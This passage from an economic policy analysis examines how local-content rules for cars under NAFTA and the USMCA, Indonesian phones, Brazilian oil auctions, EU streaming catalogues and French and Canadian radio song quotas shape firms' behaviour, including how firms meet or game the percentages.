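The firm then compares the increase, C(R) ÷ C₀, with the tariff penalty, which is the duty averaged over all the plant's sales. Cars sold in the country of assembly or outside the region owe none of this duty whether or not they comply, so they lower the average. A plant that exports little to its treaty partners therefore has a small penalty even if the official duty is high.

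Firms fall into three groups as a result. Unconstrained firms already buy at least the required share and change nothing. Constrained firms raise their share exactly to the requirement, because that costs less than paying the duty. Non-compliant firms pay the duty and return to s.

The table applies these formulas to a firm whose foreign and regional parts cost the same on average (δ = 1). θ is 4, the value that Head and his co-authors use. Without a rule, such a firm buys 50% of its parts regionally.

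| Required share | Added parts cost of complying | Regional share if the penalty is 2.5% | Regional share if the penalty is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 62.5% | 1.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 50% | 75% |
| 85% | 8.2% | 50% | 85% |
| 100% | 18.9% | 50% | 50% |

The first 12.5 percentage points of local content above the firm's own choice add 1% to its costs, and the next 12.5 add another 3%. Costs rise faster as the requirement goes up because the firm first switches the parts that are easiest to source locally.

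As the requirement rises, each firm's regional share rises too, then drops suddenly when the firm stops complying. Firms stop at different points, so the industry average rises and then falls gradually. Head and his co-authors name this pattern after the Laffer curve, the idea that tax revenue eventually falls as the tax rate rises. Some firms would comply even with a 100% rule, because regional parts cost them only slightly more or the penalty is large. If there are enough of these firms, the average may never fall.

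### Estimates for North American cars

To find the peak for real cars, Head and his co-authors use the content labels that a 1992 US law requires on new vehicles. Their data cover 2011 to 2019, when NAFTA required 62.5%, with separate figures for each car line, usually one model from one plant. The median car from a US plant had 62% North American parts, compared with 70% for Canada and 57% for Mexico. These figures exclude assembly, which is about 15% of total cost in the paper's model.

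The tariff penalties are calculated from sales records. About a tenth of the Ford Mustangs built in the United States in 2018 went to Canada or Mexico, while about four-fifths of the Ford Fiestas built in Mexico went to the United States or Canada. The Mustang had 46% North American parts and the Fiesta had 80%, as the model predicts, although two cars are weak evidence.

The simplest version of the model fits the labels badly. It predicts that 71% of car lines are at exactly 62.5%, but the data show no such spike. To get a close fit, Head and his co-authors let penalties and assembly costs differ between car lines and add measurement error. The labels could easily hide a spike, because they use a different calculation from the treaty, allow rounding to the nearest 5%, and can omit Mexican content below 15%. The missing spike therefore doesn't show that carmakers weren't adjusting their content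 to just clear the requirement.

In the fitted model, regional content averages about 67% with no rule, because car parts are expensive to ship and firms buy many nearby anyway. Requirements below about 40% change nothing. Average content peaks at only just over 70%, when the requirement is about 80%. Raising the requirement from 62.5% to 75% increases content from 68.4% to 70.1%.

This small gain is the net result of large changes in opposite directions, which Head and colleagues break down by group:

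| Response to the move from 62.5% to 75% | Share of car lines | Change in regional parts share |
|---|---|---|
| Just met the old rule, stops complying | 16.9% | −10.4% |
| Exceeded the old rule, stops complying | 7.1% | about 0 |
| Just met the old rule, meets the new one | 7.3% | +21.0% |
| Exceeded the old rule, raises content to meet the new one | 34.5% | +8.3% |
| Already above 75% | 25.8% | 0 |
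| Already paying duty | 8.3% | 0 |

About 70% of the car lines that had raised their local content just enough to meet NAFTA's requirement stop complying when the required percentage rises. Employment at parts makers still grows by 2.3% overall, but the chief lobbyist for Canadian parts manufacturers had expected local suppliers to sell 25% more.

Jobs peak at a lower required percentage than local content does, because stricter rules raise car prices and reduce sales. Head and colleagues estimate that the peak is at 78% for jobs in parts and 75.4% for jobs in parts and assembly together. The US negotiators' opening demand of 85% was above both peaks. Going from 75% to 85% would have cut parts employment by 0.6%. A 100% rule would have cut it by 4.7%, and only 4.4% of car lines would have complied.

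The job estimates are less certain than the content estimates. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024) revised the paper to separate cars from trucks, which reversed the result for cars. In the new estimates, if assembly plants stay where they are, the 75% rule reduces car employment in all three countries, while truck employment rises in Canada and Mexico because the US duty on trucks is 25%. If firms can also move assembly, North American employment falls by about half a percent for both cars and trucks.

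### Which assumptions carry the result

A stricter rule can reduce local content only if a firm has at least two parts that it could move. If the plant in the example could move only its transmission, a stricter rule might fail to bring the transmission into the region, but there would be no regional engine to lose.

The result also depends on the firm being able to drop its regional suppliers once it stops complying, and the model assumes it drops them completely. A carmaker with a long contract, or its own engine plant in Ohio, would probably adjust more slowly, so content might fall some years after the rule changed. The model also assumes that suppliers don't build new plants. Head and his co-authors accept that the case for a strict rule could be stronger if the rule persuades battery makers, for example, to set up in the region.

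A higher required percentage can reduce regional content if it leads firms to move assembly out of the region. An overseas plant cannot qualify, whatever parts it uses, so the rule gives it no reason to pay to ship regional parts across an ocean. The 2019 labels show 42% North American parts in the Volkswagen Golf GTI, built in Mexico, and 1% in the Golf R, built in Germany. If enough assembly leaves, regional content can end up lower than it would be with no rule.

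The location of the peak depends most on the size of the penalty. Head and his co-authors apply the model to trade between Britain and the European Union, where the duty on cars is 10%, and find that raising the requirement from 55% to 75% increases parts employment by 6.8% in Britain and 3.3% in the EU. These figures are rough because they use cost estimates from North America, but they suggest that an 80% peak is specific to one industry and its tariffs.

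The model also treats every part as wholly regional or wholly foreign and assumes that the firm reports its share accurately, so it leaves out roll-up. A firm that can use roll-up to report 75% regional content when the actual share is 62.5% has a cheaper option than changing suppliers or paying the duty. More firms would then comply than the model predicts, but their actual regional content would be lower than the percentage they report.

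### Duty-paid imports after 2020

Customs data show that more importers did start paying duty. GAO's *USTR Should Improve Coordination on New Automotive Rules of Origin* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compares the three years before the USMCA took effect with the three years after. Vehicle imports from Canada and Mexico on which importers paid duty rose from $1.1 billion to $16.5 billion, and 91% of the later figure came from Mexico. Industry representatives told the auditors that some importers had chosen to pay the 2.5% duty instead of following the new rules.

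Duty-paid vehicles rose from 0.5% of the total in 2019 ($517 million) to 8.2% in 2023 ($8.9 billion), according to annual figures from the US Trade Representative's office reported in *Trade report shows soaring auto tariffs under US-Mexico-Canada pact* (Palmer, 2024). At 2.5%, the duty on $8.9 billion is about $220 million.

Importers still claimed the tariff preference on more than 90% of vehicle imports by value in 2023, so the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA and the North American electric vehicle transition* overstates the change when it cites the GAO figures as evidence that carmakers have tended to forgo the preference. In the model, about 32% of car lines do not comply when the requirement is 75%, but many of these are US-built cars that hardly appear in US import data. Thirteen carmakers also had permission to phase in the rules more slowly, and roll-up may have helped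 others to qualify.

The best evidence that firms weigh the duty against the cost of complying comes from comparing cars with trucks. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Mexican cars entering the United States under the preference fell from 99.4% to 86.8%. The share for Mexican trucks, which face the 25% duty, fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Both faced the same pandemic and the same rise in the required percentage. Canadian trucks fit this pattern less well, because their share fell from 97.8% to 94.2%, a larger drop than for Canadian cars.

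This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the higher percentage, because the USMCA also introduced a 70% rule for steel and aluminium and a requirement that 40–45% of a vehicle's content come from workers earning at least $16 an hour, which is hard to meet with Mexican parts. Importers of used vehicles also began paying more duty. Customs records don't show what a firm did after it stopped claiming the tariff preference, so we can't tell from them whether it replaced regional parts with foreign ones.

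USTR's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on content. Between 2017 and 2024, the US share of the value in transport equipment imported from Mexico fell from 23.1% to 18.3%, while China's share rose from 4.5% to 7.1%. But Mexico's own share rose from 50.9% to 57.2%, so the combined US and Mexican share rose slightly, from 74.0% to 75.5%. These figures show no sign of a fall in regional content, but they cover more than cars and start three years before the new rules.

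The US International Trade Commission's *USMCA Automotive Rules of Origin* (2025) combines a survey of manufacturers with an economic model. It estimates that by the end of 2024 the rules had added about 5,400 US jobs in parts production and eliminated about 300 in vehicle production. It also estimates that US plants made roughly 15,000 fewer vehicles because of the rules. Parts production rose and assembly fell, as in Grossman's analysis, and in the United States the gain in parts was larger than the loss in assembly.

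### The 2025 tariffs and a larger penalty

Since April 2025, the separate 25% US duty on cars has raised the penalty for not qualifying under the USMCA. The importer of a qualifying car can apply to pay that duty only on the car's non-US content. If the $20,000 car in the example contains $5,000 of US content, the importer owes $3,750 when the car qualifies and $5,500, including the ordinary duty, when it doesn't. Qualifying now saves $1,750 instead of $500, so the plant would spend the extra $600 to meet the 75% rule.

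The share of vehicle imports claiming the preference rose from 92.6% in 2024 to 94.7% in 2025, and the share for parts rose from 62.1% to 70.9%. USTR attributes the increase for parts to the new duties, from which qualifying parts are exempt. But in July 2025 the Census Bureau began counting claims on goods that were already duty-free, which may account for some of the rise. The vehicle share had also begun to recover in 2024, before the duties existed. Because the new duty rewards US content specifically, a carmaker may now move work from Mexico to the United States without changing its regional percentage.

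The United Automobile Workers union has proposed raising the ordinary US duty on cars from 2.5% to 10%. In the model, this would keep more firms in compliance and raise the required percentage at which local content peaks. It would also quadruple the duty an exporter saves on each qualifying car, whether the car qualified through new suppliers or through a more favorable calculation.

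## Local content quotas for phones in Indonesia and oil equipment in Brazil

A carmaker that misses the USMCA's 75% can still sell its cars if it pays a duty. A phone maker that misses Indonesia's percentage cannot legally sell the phone there, and an oil company that misses the percentage in its Brazilian contract owes a fine. Both governments softened these rules. Indonesia lets phone makers choose the formula, and for many years Brazil let oil companies choose the percentage.

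### Indonesia's three routes

Indonesia calls its local content percentage TKDN, short for *Tingkat Komponen Dalam Negeri*, or domestic component level. The minimum for 4G phones rose from 20% to 30% in January 2017, according to UNCTAD's *Increase of minimum local content requirement for smartphones* (2017). A 2021 regulation sets the minimum at 35%, and phones below that are not allowed to circulate in the country, according to VIVA's *Government Reviews Higher Local Content Rules for Tech Industry*. Many news reports on the Apple dispute gave the minimum as 40%, perhaps because Apple's certificates show that figure.

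Indonesia's Ministry of Industry set the calculation method in *Peraturan Menteri Perindustrian Nomor 29/M-IND/PER/7/2017* (2017). The regulation lets a company choose between two sets of weights or use a third route that isn't based on the phone itself.

| Route | Manufacturing | Development (design, firmware) | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Software | 10% | 20% | 70% |
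| Investment | Score depends only on money committed to an innovation centre | | |

The trade formulas described earlier divide one sum of money by another, but Indonesia's phone score awards fixed points for a list of tasks, so its percentage is not a share of cost or value. A locally made rear camera earns 10 of the 100 manufacturing points and a locally made charger earns 3, regardless of what they cost. Using any Indonesian workers in final assembly earns half a point, and using any assembly machine earns one.

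Ten imported parts, including the display, the battery and both cameras, still earn one point each. Suppose a company imports all the phone's components separately and assembles it in Indonesia. It gets 10 points for the imported parts, 2 for workers and 3 for machines. Mounting the chips on the circuit board locally adds 8, and printing the box, manual and label locally adds 3. These 26 manufacturing points are worth 18.2% of the total at the standard weight. If the company also earns 17 of the 20 points for development, the phone reaches 35.2% and passes, even though its only locally made component is the packaging.

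The software route suits an expensive imported phone. The phone's import price must be at least 6 million rupiah, roughly $450 at the time, and it must come with seven local apps, or fourteen games, that each have at least a million monthly users. The company must also install the software in Indonesia, use servers there and earn at least 8% for development. With 8% for development and nothing for manufacturing, the phone would need only about 39% of the app points to reach 35%.

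An app earns points for promotional items as well as for programming. Its logo, a short description and a sample screenshot earn half a point each. Under the software weights, those three items add 1.05 percentage points to the phone's local content, more than the 0.8 added by a battery made entirely in Indonesia, cells included. Under the standard weights, the same battery would add 5.6 percentage points and the promotional items 0.15.

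For the investment route, a company proposes a three-year plan for an innovation centre, which can be used for training and education as well as research. Committing at least 250 billion rupiah earns a local content score of 20%. The score rises in steps of five percentage points, to 35% above 700 billion and 40% above 1 trillion (about $75 million in 2017). These steps are notches, and the one at 700 billion is the one that matters because the minimum score is 35%.

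This amount doesn't depend on how many phones the company sells. For a company that sells a million phones a year in Indonesia at 10 million rupiah each, 700 billion rupiah is 2.3% of three years' sales, and for a company with twice the sales, it is 1.2%. Every phone in the plan counts as 35% local in both cases, so the companies that sell the most pay the smallest share of their sales for the same rating.

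The ministry issues the certificate based on the proposal, before the company has spent the money. It then checks progress every four months. If the company misses its targets, the ministry can demand more capital or freeze or revoke the certificate. To renew after three years, the company must add at least 30% to its original investment.

According to the regulation, the government allowed this flexibility to strengthen the industry's structure and steer long-term innovation. A country that cannot make advanced phone components may reasonably prefer trained programmers to a token assembly line. But companies that had already built factories had grounds to object. In 2016, when the government was still designing the routes, a commentator quoted by The Jakarta Post (2016) warned that a software-only option would provoke manufacturers that had invested heavily. Samsung, for example, had opened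 a plant near Jakarta in 2015 that could make about 1.5 million phones and tablets a year.

### Apple's academies and the iPhone 16 ban

Apple chose the investment route. Databoks, an Indonesian data service, reported as the iPhone 7 neared its local launch that the company was using this route to sell 4G phones and tablets without moving any production to Indonesia. Apple opened its first developer academy there in 2018, near Jakarta, to teach people to write apps, and later added others. Investment in a school could therefore count as local content for an iPhone assembled in China. This was lawful use of a generous formula, since the ministry had written the option into the rule. It was also close to gaming, because the percentage rose without any change in the phone, but the academies did serve the rule's stated aim of building local skills.

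In October 2024, Indonesia blocked sales of the new iPhone 16 over an unkept investment promise. The ministry said Apple had invested about 1.5 trillion rupiah of the 1.7 trillion it had committed, a gap of roughly $15 million. Finding this shortfall did not require inspecting an iPhone, and the ministry did not accuse Apple of forging a certificate.

The ban continued after Apple closed the gap. Apple first offered another $100 million, then a $1 billion investment that included a plant for AirTags, its small tracking devices. In January 2025 the industry minister, Agus Gumiwang Kartasasmita, said he had no reason to certify the iPhone 16 because an AirTag was an accessory and not a phone component, according to Fortune (2025). His objection makes sense under the manufacturing route. The investment route has never required phone components, but an AirTag factory would have failed there too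 because it isn't an innovation centre.

Apple had made up the missing investment by late February, but the ban still stood (Juwita, 2025, *Apple clears investment shortfall in Indonesia, yet iPhone 16 ban still stands*). Apple then agreed to two plants and a chip research centre (Fortune, 2025, *Apple tries to end Indonesia's iPhone ban with a deal*). The two sides signed a memorandum on 26 February, and the minister promised to process the certificates "immediately" (Tasyarani, 2025, *Indonesia, Apple agree to lift iPhone 16 sales ban*). Sales began on 11 April, after two other ministries issued further permits (AppleInsider, 2025).

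The $1 billion on offer was about sixteen times the sum that earns 40% under the regulation, which suggests that the published table no longer determined how much a company had to invest. This is partly because the regulation lets officials judge whether a proposal's budget is sound and whether it benefits industry, and requires the company to return to them every three years. The ministry could use that discretion to get more from a company that had found a cheap way to comply. The discretion also makes the percentage a poor guide to what a company must do, since two companies with equal investments could face different demands.

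### The 2025 reform and the American exemption

In September 2025 the ministry replaced its general local content rule from 2011, which divided the cost of domestic components by the cost of production, much as a net cost formula does. The new rule, Regulation 35 of 2025, allows up to 20 extra percentage points for research and intellectual property, according to the law firm Ashurst. A product with 20% local content by cost could therefore be certified at 40%. *Indonesia Recasts Local Content as Investment Incentive* (2025), by the law firm Makarim, traces the change to longstanding concerns that the rules were putting off foreign investors.

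Phones have their own regulation, and Apple's later dealings suggest its investments in Indonesia still count. In September 2026, CNN Indonesia's *Kantongi TKDN, Kapan iPhone Duo hingga 18 Pro Max Rilis di Indonesia?* (2026) reported that the iPhone 18 Pro, the 18 Pro Max and the folding iPhone Duo had received 40%, the top score in the investment table. On 1 December, a new industry minister, Muhammad Sarmuji, said he hoped Apple would raise its percentage by expanding its academies, according to Antara News' *Indonesia seeks to link digital talent with manufacturers* (2026).

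A trade agreement with the United States may soon make the calculation irrelevant for Apple. The text, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), obliges Indonesia to exempt "U.S. companies and U.S. goods" from local content requirements. Because the exemption covers companies as well as goods, an iPhone assembled in India or China would presumably qualify, while Samsung would still need its 35%. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the deal as final in February, but in October Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it a proposed agreement. It takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date.

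### Did Indonesia's phone industry grow?

Phone assembly in Indonesia did grow. Krisna's *The War on Illegal Phones* cites ministry figures showing that phone imports fell every year from 2014 to 2017, including a 40% drop in 2016, and that investment by phone makers rose. The import figures may overstate the decline, because they leave out smuggled phones and a sales ban gives smugglers more business.

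According to more recent figures from Antara News, Indonesia made 23.4 million phones and tablets and imported 3 million, so over 88% of new devices were made domestically. The article gives these as totals for October 2026, but they probably cover the year to date, since the country's factories can make only about 10 million devices a month. If so, the factories are running at about a quarter of capacity.

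The 88% is a count of devices, and a phone assembled from imported parts counts as a whole device. It therefore shows that companies moved final assembly to Indonesia, a real change that brought jobs. It gives very little information about whether Indonesian firms now make displays, chips or cameras, and under the points system a company has little reason to buy these parts locally once it has passed 35%.

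### Promises that won oil auctions in Brazil

In Brazil, each oil company chose its own quota. From the first licensing auction in 1999, the oil regulator, ANP, scored bids partly on the share of goods and services each company promised to buy from Brazilian suppliers. In the rounds held from 2005 to 2015, this promise was worth 20 points out of 100, with 5 for the exploration phase and 15 for development, when the company drills production wells and installs platforms. The cash payment for the block and the promised exploration work were worth 40 points each. ANP also set lower and upper limits on the promises, such as 55% and 65% for the development of a deep-water block.

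A hypothetical auction shows why a company might promise more local content than it can deliver. Two companies offer the same exploration work, and each offer is scored in proportion to the best one in its category. The first company promises 55% local content in development, which it can deliver, and the second promises 65%, which it can't. The false promise gives the second company a 2.3-point advantage. If both are to have the same total score and the second company offers $100 million in cash, the first has to offer about $106 million.

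The penalty for missing the promise was severe on paper. Under the contracts from those rounds, a company that fell short of its commitment by less than 65% paid 60% of the shortfall, and the rate climbed towards 100% for larger shortfalls. If the winner spends $2 billion on development and buys 55% of it in Brazil, it is $200 million short and owes $120 million, far more than the $6 million advantage its promise gave it at the auction.

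But most exploration blocks never become oil fields. If a block has a one-in-ten chance of becoming one and the fine falls due ten years later, the fine's expected cost at a 10% discount rate is only $4.6 million. Overpromising is then profitable even if the company expects to pay any fine in full, and more profitable if the fine might be waived.

Some companies missed their percentages without having bluffed in their bids. Companies had to commit to separate percentages for dozens of items, such as valves, pumps and hulls, years before they knew what they would find or which Brazilian suppliers would exist. A company could promise in good faith and still fail because a shipyard went bankrupt. The bids alone aren't enough to tell which companies were bluffing, since an optimistic company would have promised the same percentages.

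### Certificates, fines and waivers

For contracts from 2005 on, accredited firms, rather than the oil company, certified local content. They examined each supplier's product and calculated its percentage with a version of the build-down formula, so a supplier that charged more for the same pump got a higher percentage.

The fines are mainly evidence of promises that companies could not or did not keep, rather than of false certification. A company that pays for a shortfall has usually reported it honestly, while one with false certificates would have appeared to meet its commitment and owed nothing. The fines therefore don't measure how many inflated certificates went unnoticed.

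The contracts also allowed waivers, for example when there was no Brazilian supplier, or when local prices or delivery times were excessive. This protected companies from paying for shortages they hadn't caused. It also weakened the auction, because a company could beat its rivals with a promise and later ask the regulator to cancel it.

### The retreat from bidding on content

Before the 2017 reforms, companies normally had to buy up to 90% of their equipment and services from local firms, according to BNamericas' *Brazil scraps local content rules for marginal oilfield auction*. ANP dropped the requirement for an auction of marginal onshore fields in May 2017, reasoning that the companies operating such fields are small. It awarded eight of the nine areas on offer, though the result doesn't show how many it would have awarded under the old rules.

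The larger change came in the fourteenth round, that September, when ANP removed local content from the bid criteria, as the trade magazine Drilling Contractor reported. Companies could no longer improve their bids by promising more of it. ANP replaced the companies' own figures for a long list of items with fixed minimums for broad categories. The minimum was 50% onshore. Offshore, it was 18% for exploration, 25% for wells, 40% for the subsea systems that gather the oil, and 25% for platforms.

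In April 2018, ANP's Resolution 726 let companies amend contracts they had already signed, and set rules for waivers, for adjusting percentages and for transferring surplus local content, as T&B Petroleum's *ANP Introduces Regulations on Local Content* (2018) describes. The proposal ANP had put out for consultation let a company keep its original terms or switch to those of the newer rounds. ANP argued that percentages "more in line with the current supply chain" would unlock investment and bring orders to Brazilian industry sooner, T&B Petroleum reported. In effect, ANP was admitting that some of the old percentages were out of line with what Brazilian suppliers could deliver.

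The argument has some force, since a platform that is never built creates no jobs in Brazil. But the amendments also rewarded bidders who had promised too much. In the hypothetical auction, the company that promised 65% keeps the block and gets a lower requirement, while the one that honestly offered 55% has lost the block for good. If companies expect such relief, they have even less reason to bid realistically. Ending the contest over percentages removed the incentive to overpromise on new blocks, and it was probably the more important reform.

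A 2024 law added more incentives for local investment, including letting companies transfer surplus local content between contracts (T&B Petroleum, 2025). A company that buys 35% locally on a contract with a 25% minimum can use the extra to cover a shortfall on another contract. This cuts the cost of complying, but it lets the company concentrate its Brazilian purchases in the easiest categories, leaving less demand for the suppliers that the rules were meant to develop.

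Shipbuilding is the clearest example of an industry that grew under the older rules. The shipbuilders' association, Sinaval, counted about 2,000 shipyard workers in 2000 and more than 80,000 in 2014. The content rules explain only part of this growth, which coincided with huge offshore discoveries, subsidised loans and a surge of orders from Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. Most of those jobs then disappeared within a few years, after the oil price collapsed and a corruption investigation hit Petrobras and several of its contractors. The yards' rapid decline when Petrobras's orders stopped suggests that few of them had become competitive abroad.

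## National content quotas on radio, television and streaming

A content rule for cars or oil platforms can add up the cost of the parts, but a quota for songs or films needs another unit, and the choice of unit can decide whether a broadcaster passes. *La diversité musicale en radio* (2025), a study by France's national music centre (CNM), covers the songs that 65 radio stations played in 2024. French-language songs made up 23% of the different titles, 35% of the plays and 41% of the audience, which CNM calculates by weighting each play by the number of people listening. Under a 40% quota, these stations as a group would pass if the quota were measured by audience, but fail if it were measured by titles or plays.

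Under EU law, television channels must reserve most of their transmission time for European works, so they count hours, while streaming services count titles.

### The EU's 30% rule for streaming catalogues

Since a 2018 reform, European works must make up at least 30% of an on-demand service's catalogue, and the service must give them prominence. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines pursuant to Article 13(7) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2020) recommend calculating the share by counting titles. A film counts as one title, and so does a season of a series, regardless of how many episodes it has. Each national catalogue has to reach 30% separately, so a service can't make up for a low share in Ireland with a high one in France.

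The Commission reasoned that a television channel has to drop one programme to show another, while a streaming catalogue has room for both. It also thought regulators could check titles more easily than hours, and it worried that counting hours would reward long series. The 10% of EU-made television fiction titles with more than 26 episodes account for 67% of the hours.

Counting titles rewards short works instead. Suppose a service offers 1,000 titles averaging four hours each, 200 of them European. Subscribers watch a million hours a month, 20% of it European. The table shows three things the service could do, assuming any new titles attract only 1,000 extra hours of viewing a month and nobody was watching the titles it removes.

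| Change to the catalogue | European share of titles | European share of hours offered | European share of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Add 143 one-hour European TV films | 30.0% | 22.8% | 20.1% |
| Add four 150-hour seasons of a European soap | 20.3% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Remove 334 non-European titles | 30.0% | 30.0% | 20% |

With the 143 cheap films, the service meets the rule, and its subscribers watch almost exactly what they watched before. Removing titles works just as well and costs nothing, because the rule sets a share, not a number of titles. The guidelines let national authorities give extra weight to expensive productions, which helps a service that buys high-end drama, but a cheap film still counts as a full title.

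Padding catalogues with obscure European films to meet the quota is a hypothetical loophole, and there is a little evidence against it. *Promotion of European works*, a presentation by Grece and Tran for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that 40% of the European films in catalogues never had a cinema release in the EU, compared with 60% of the films from elsewhere. If services were padding their catalogues this way, one might expect the European figure to be the higher of the two.

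### What services offer and what people watch

National governments reported that European works made up an average of 64% of catalogues in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024). But they supplied data for only 533 of the 1,444 non-exempt services, and most of those 533 were small and local. An independent study of 1,062 services in February 2023 found an average of 35%. Disney+ had 12% in Italy and Ireland, and Apple TV+ had 14%. Both services were far below the 30% quota, though these figures are researchers' estimates and not rulings by a regulator.

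Individual services can also fall below 30% when the average is above it. In Grece and Tran's data for February 2025, about 45% of roughly 1,170 catalogues had a European share of 30% or less. Some of these catalogues belong to niche services, and small services may be exempt. The Observatory also assigns each work to its first country of production, which can misclassify a co-production.

The average shows no clear effect of the rule. It was 35% in 2023, slightly below the 36% that an earlier study for the Commission found for 2021. However, the later sample was larger, and the share held steady or rose in every country compared except Romania. Only 17 member states had the 30% rule in force during 2020 and 2021, so the 2023 figures may be too early to show much.

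The average also depends on how researchers count titles. Grece (2025), in *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues*, found that 46% of the different titles available somewhere in the EU were European. The figure fell to 32% when he counted a title once for every catalogue that carried it, because each US title tends to appear in more catalogues.

The European share of viewing time is lower still. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025) covers Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries from January to September 2024. European works, including British ones, made up 25% of viewing time, and works from the EU alone made up 16%.

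Grece and Tran find that when films and series are counted separately, the European share of viewing is nearly the same as the European share of what is on offer. European films were 32% of the films on offer and 32% of film viewing, and European series were 23% of the seasons on offer and 24% of series viewing. The overall European shares of titles and viewing differ because films make up most of the titles in a catalogue, while series take up 78% of viewing time. A service can therefore meet a title quota mainly with films and leave its series largely unchanged, even though people watch series far more.

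The prominence requirement is meant to get people to watch European works, but national laws define it loosely. Dutch law requires services to bring European works to the public's attention. Bulgarian law is more specific and lists promotional campaigns, a search option and a section for European works that viewers can reach from the homepage. A service could provide all three without many people using them. The viewing figures don't show whether prominence works, because they don't compare similar services with and without it.

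Some governments measure spending as well as, or instead of, counting titles. France sets higher quotas (60% for European works and 40% for works in French), but a service can negotiate lower ones if it invests in new French-language productions by independent companies. In Canada, foreign streaming services with more than C$25 million in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue must spend at least 15% of that revenue on Canadian programming, according to *CRTC Establishes New Frameworks for Discoverability and Canadian Programming Expenditures*, a summary by the law firm Blakes. Cheap filler does little to meet a spending rule, but a company might meet one by overpaying a sister company for programs.

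### How French radio stations met the song quota

Since 1994, French law has required private radio stations to make at least 40% of the songs they play French-language, and half of those songs must come from new artists or be new releases. In *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées*, a review of the quota, members of parliament Provendier and Victory (2019) recalled that some stations had previously played as little as 5%. A song counts as French if more than half of its lyrics are in French or a regional language of France. A few extra words can therefore change a song's status, and the two members understood that some very well-known artists know this.

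Provendier and Victory also report that some stations played sixty French songs in a row early in the morning to meet the quota. A station that normally plays 15 songs an hour over 16 counted hours could fill the first hour with sixty one-minute excerpts of French songs. It would then play 285 songs that day and need 114 French ones, so only 54 of the remaining 225, or 24%, would have to be French. This is clear gaming, but Provendier and Victory don't name the stations or say how many did it.

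The regulator responded in 2011 by raising the minimum time a song must play to count towards the quota from one minute to two, with an exception for shorter songs that a station plays in full, according to a report on the Vie publique website. The quota also applies only when many people listen, currently 6 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. on weekdays and slightly shorter hours at weekends, according to CNM's *La radio en 2024* (2025).

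With the two-minute minimum, sixty songs take at least two hours unless they are very short, so the trick no longer saves much airtime. The evidence on listening hours is less direct. In 2024, French-language songs made up about 38% of plays during the day and 30% overnight, when the quota doesn't apply, which suggests the quota raises the daytime share. One objection, made in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale during the 2016 reform, was that the law still didn't guarantee French songs a place at peak times. In 2024, though, their share between 6 and 9 a.m. was also about 38%. These figures are averages for 65 stations, including public ones, so an individual station could still keep French songs out of its breakfast show.

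### The 2016 limit on repetition

A station could also meet the quota by playing a few French hits over and over. Féron, in *Question écrite n° 55287*, told the culture minister that just fifty songs had accounted for half of all plays of new French-language songs in 2013. Féron, Pouzol and colleagues (2015) reported in *Amendement n° AC282* that on some stations, ten songs made up as much as 75% of French-language plays in a month. This was lawful because the quota counted plays, regardless of how many different songs they came from. The repetition did get French onto the air, which was one of the quota's aims, but it did little for new artists.

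The amendment, which became part of a 2016 law, capped the credit for the ten most-played French songs at half of a station's French-language plays. Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs in a month, 400 of them French, and ten hits account for 300 of those 400 plays. Only 200 of those 300 plays count, so the station scores 30% and fails. It can pass by replacing 100 plays of the hits with other French songs, or by keeping all 300 and raising its plays of other French songs from 100 to about 167, for a French total of about 467.

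Stations did start playing a wider range of French songs. The regulator's 2019 study of four major stations, which Provendier and Victory cite, found that the number of different French-language songs had risen by 23% to 46%, and that very heavy repetition of French songs had almost disappeared. The study had no comparison group, but the rule was designed to produce this change, and it's hard to think of another reason stations would have made it so quickly.

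The limit didn't apply to foreign songs, so stations could keep repeating them. Between 2015 and the first half of 2019, the number of French-language songs among the 100 most played rose from 33 to 46, but the number of French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two. More artists got some airtime, and the biggest French hits lost ground to foreign ones. French-language songs were 41% of plays in 2018, just above the standard quota, so the reform mostly changed how stations divided plays among French-language songs.

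### The broadcasters' objections

Commercial music stations unanimously oppose the limit. They say it interferes with their choice of music, hurts their business and drives listeners away. Their point about repetition is reasonable, since CNM notes that people listen to music stations for an average of 1 hour 49 minutes a day, so a new song needs frequent plays before many of them hear it, let alone recognise it. But seven in ten French people told pollsters that they hear the same songs too often on the radio.

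Stations also say that the limit has led them to replace music with talk at peak times. If so, the quota doesn't measure the loss of music, because a station can play half as many songs and keep the same percentage of French songs. Provendier and Victory accept that stations were playing less music and that music stations were losing listeners, but point out that competition from streaming could explain both.

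Some stations have trouble finding enough French-language songs to meet their quotas. In 2018, French-language songs made up 16% of the dance songs and 31% of the pop and rock songs that record companies sent to radio stations. Skyrock, which plays a lot of French rap, meets its quota easily. Latina, a Latin music station, had to add zouk to meet its quota. Zouk is a Caribbean style often sung in French Creole, which counts toward it as a regional language.

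The law lets some stations play fewer French-language songs. Stations that promote young talent can play as little as 35%, and those that specialise in discovering new music can play as little as 15% if all of those songs are new releases or by new artists. Since 2016, most other stations can also get a quota five percentage points lower if they commit to a more varied playlist. The regulator found more variety on the three such stations it studied, though non-French songs seem to have benefited slightly more.

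In 2021 the regulator began judging compliance on a quarterly average, much as Provendier and Victory had suggested for the repetition limit. A station can now play a hit heavily in one month and make up for it in the next two.

### Canada's separate test for weekday daytime

At least 35% of the popular music that Canadian radio stations play each week must be Canadian, according to the CRTC's *Canadian Content for Radio and Television*, a fact sheet from the broadcasting regulator. Commercial stations must also reach 35% between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, under regulations published by the Government of Canada (2011). French-language stations must meet an additional daytime quota of 55% for vocal music in French. Songs count only if the station plays them in full, so stations can't use excerpts to meet the quotas.

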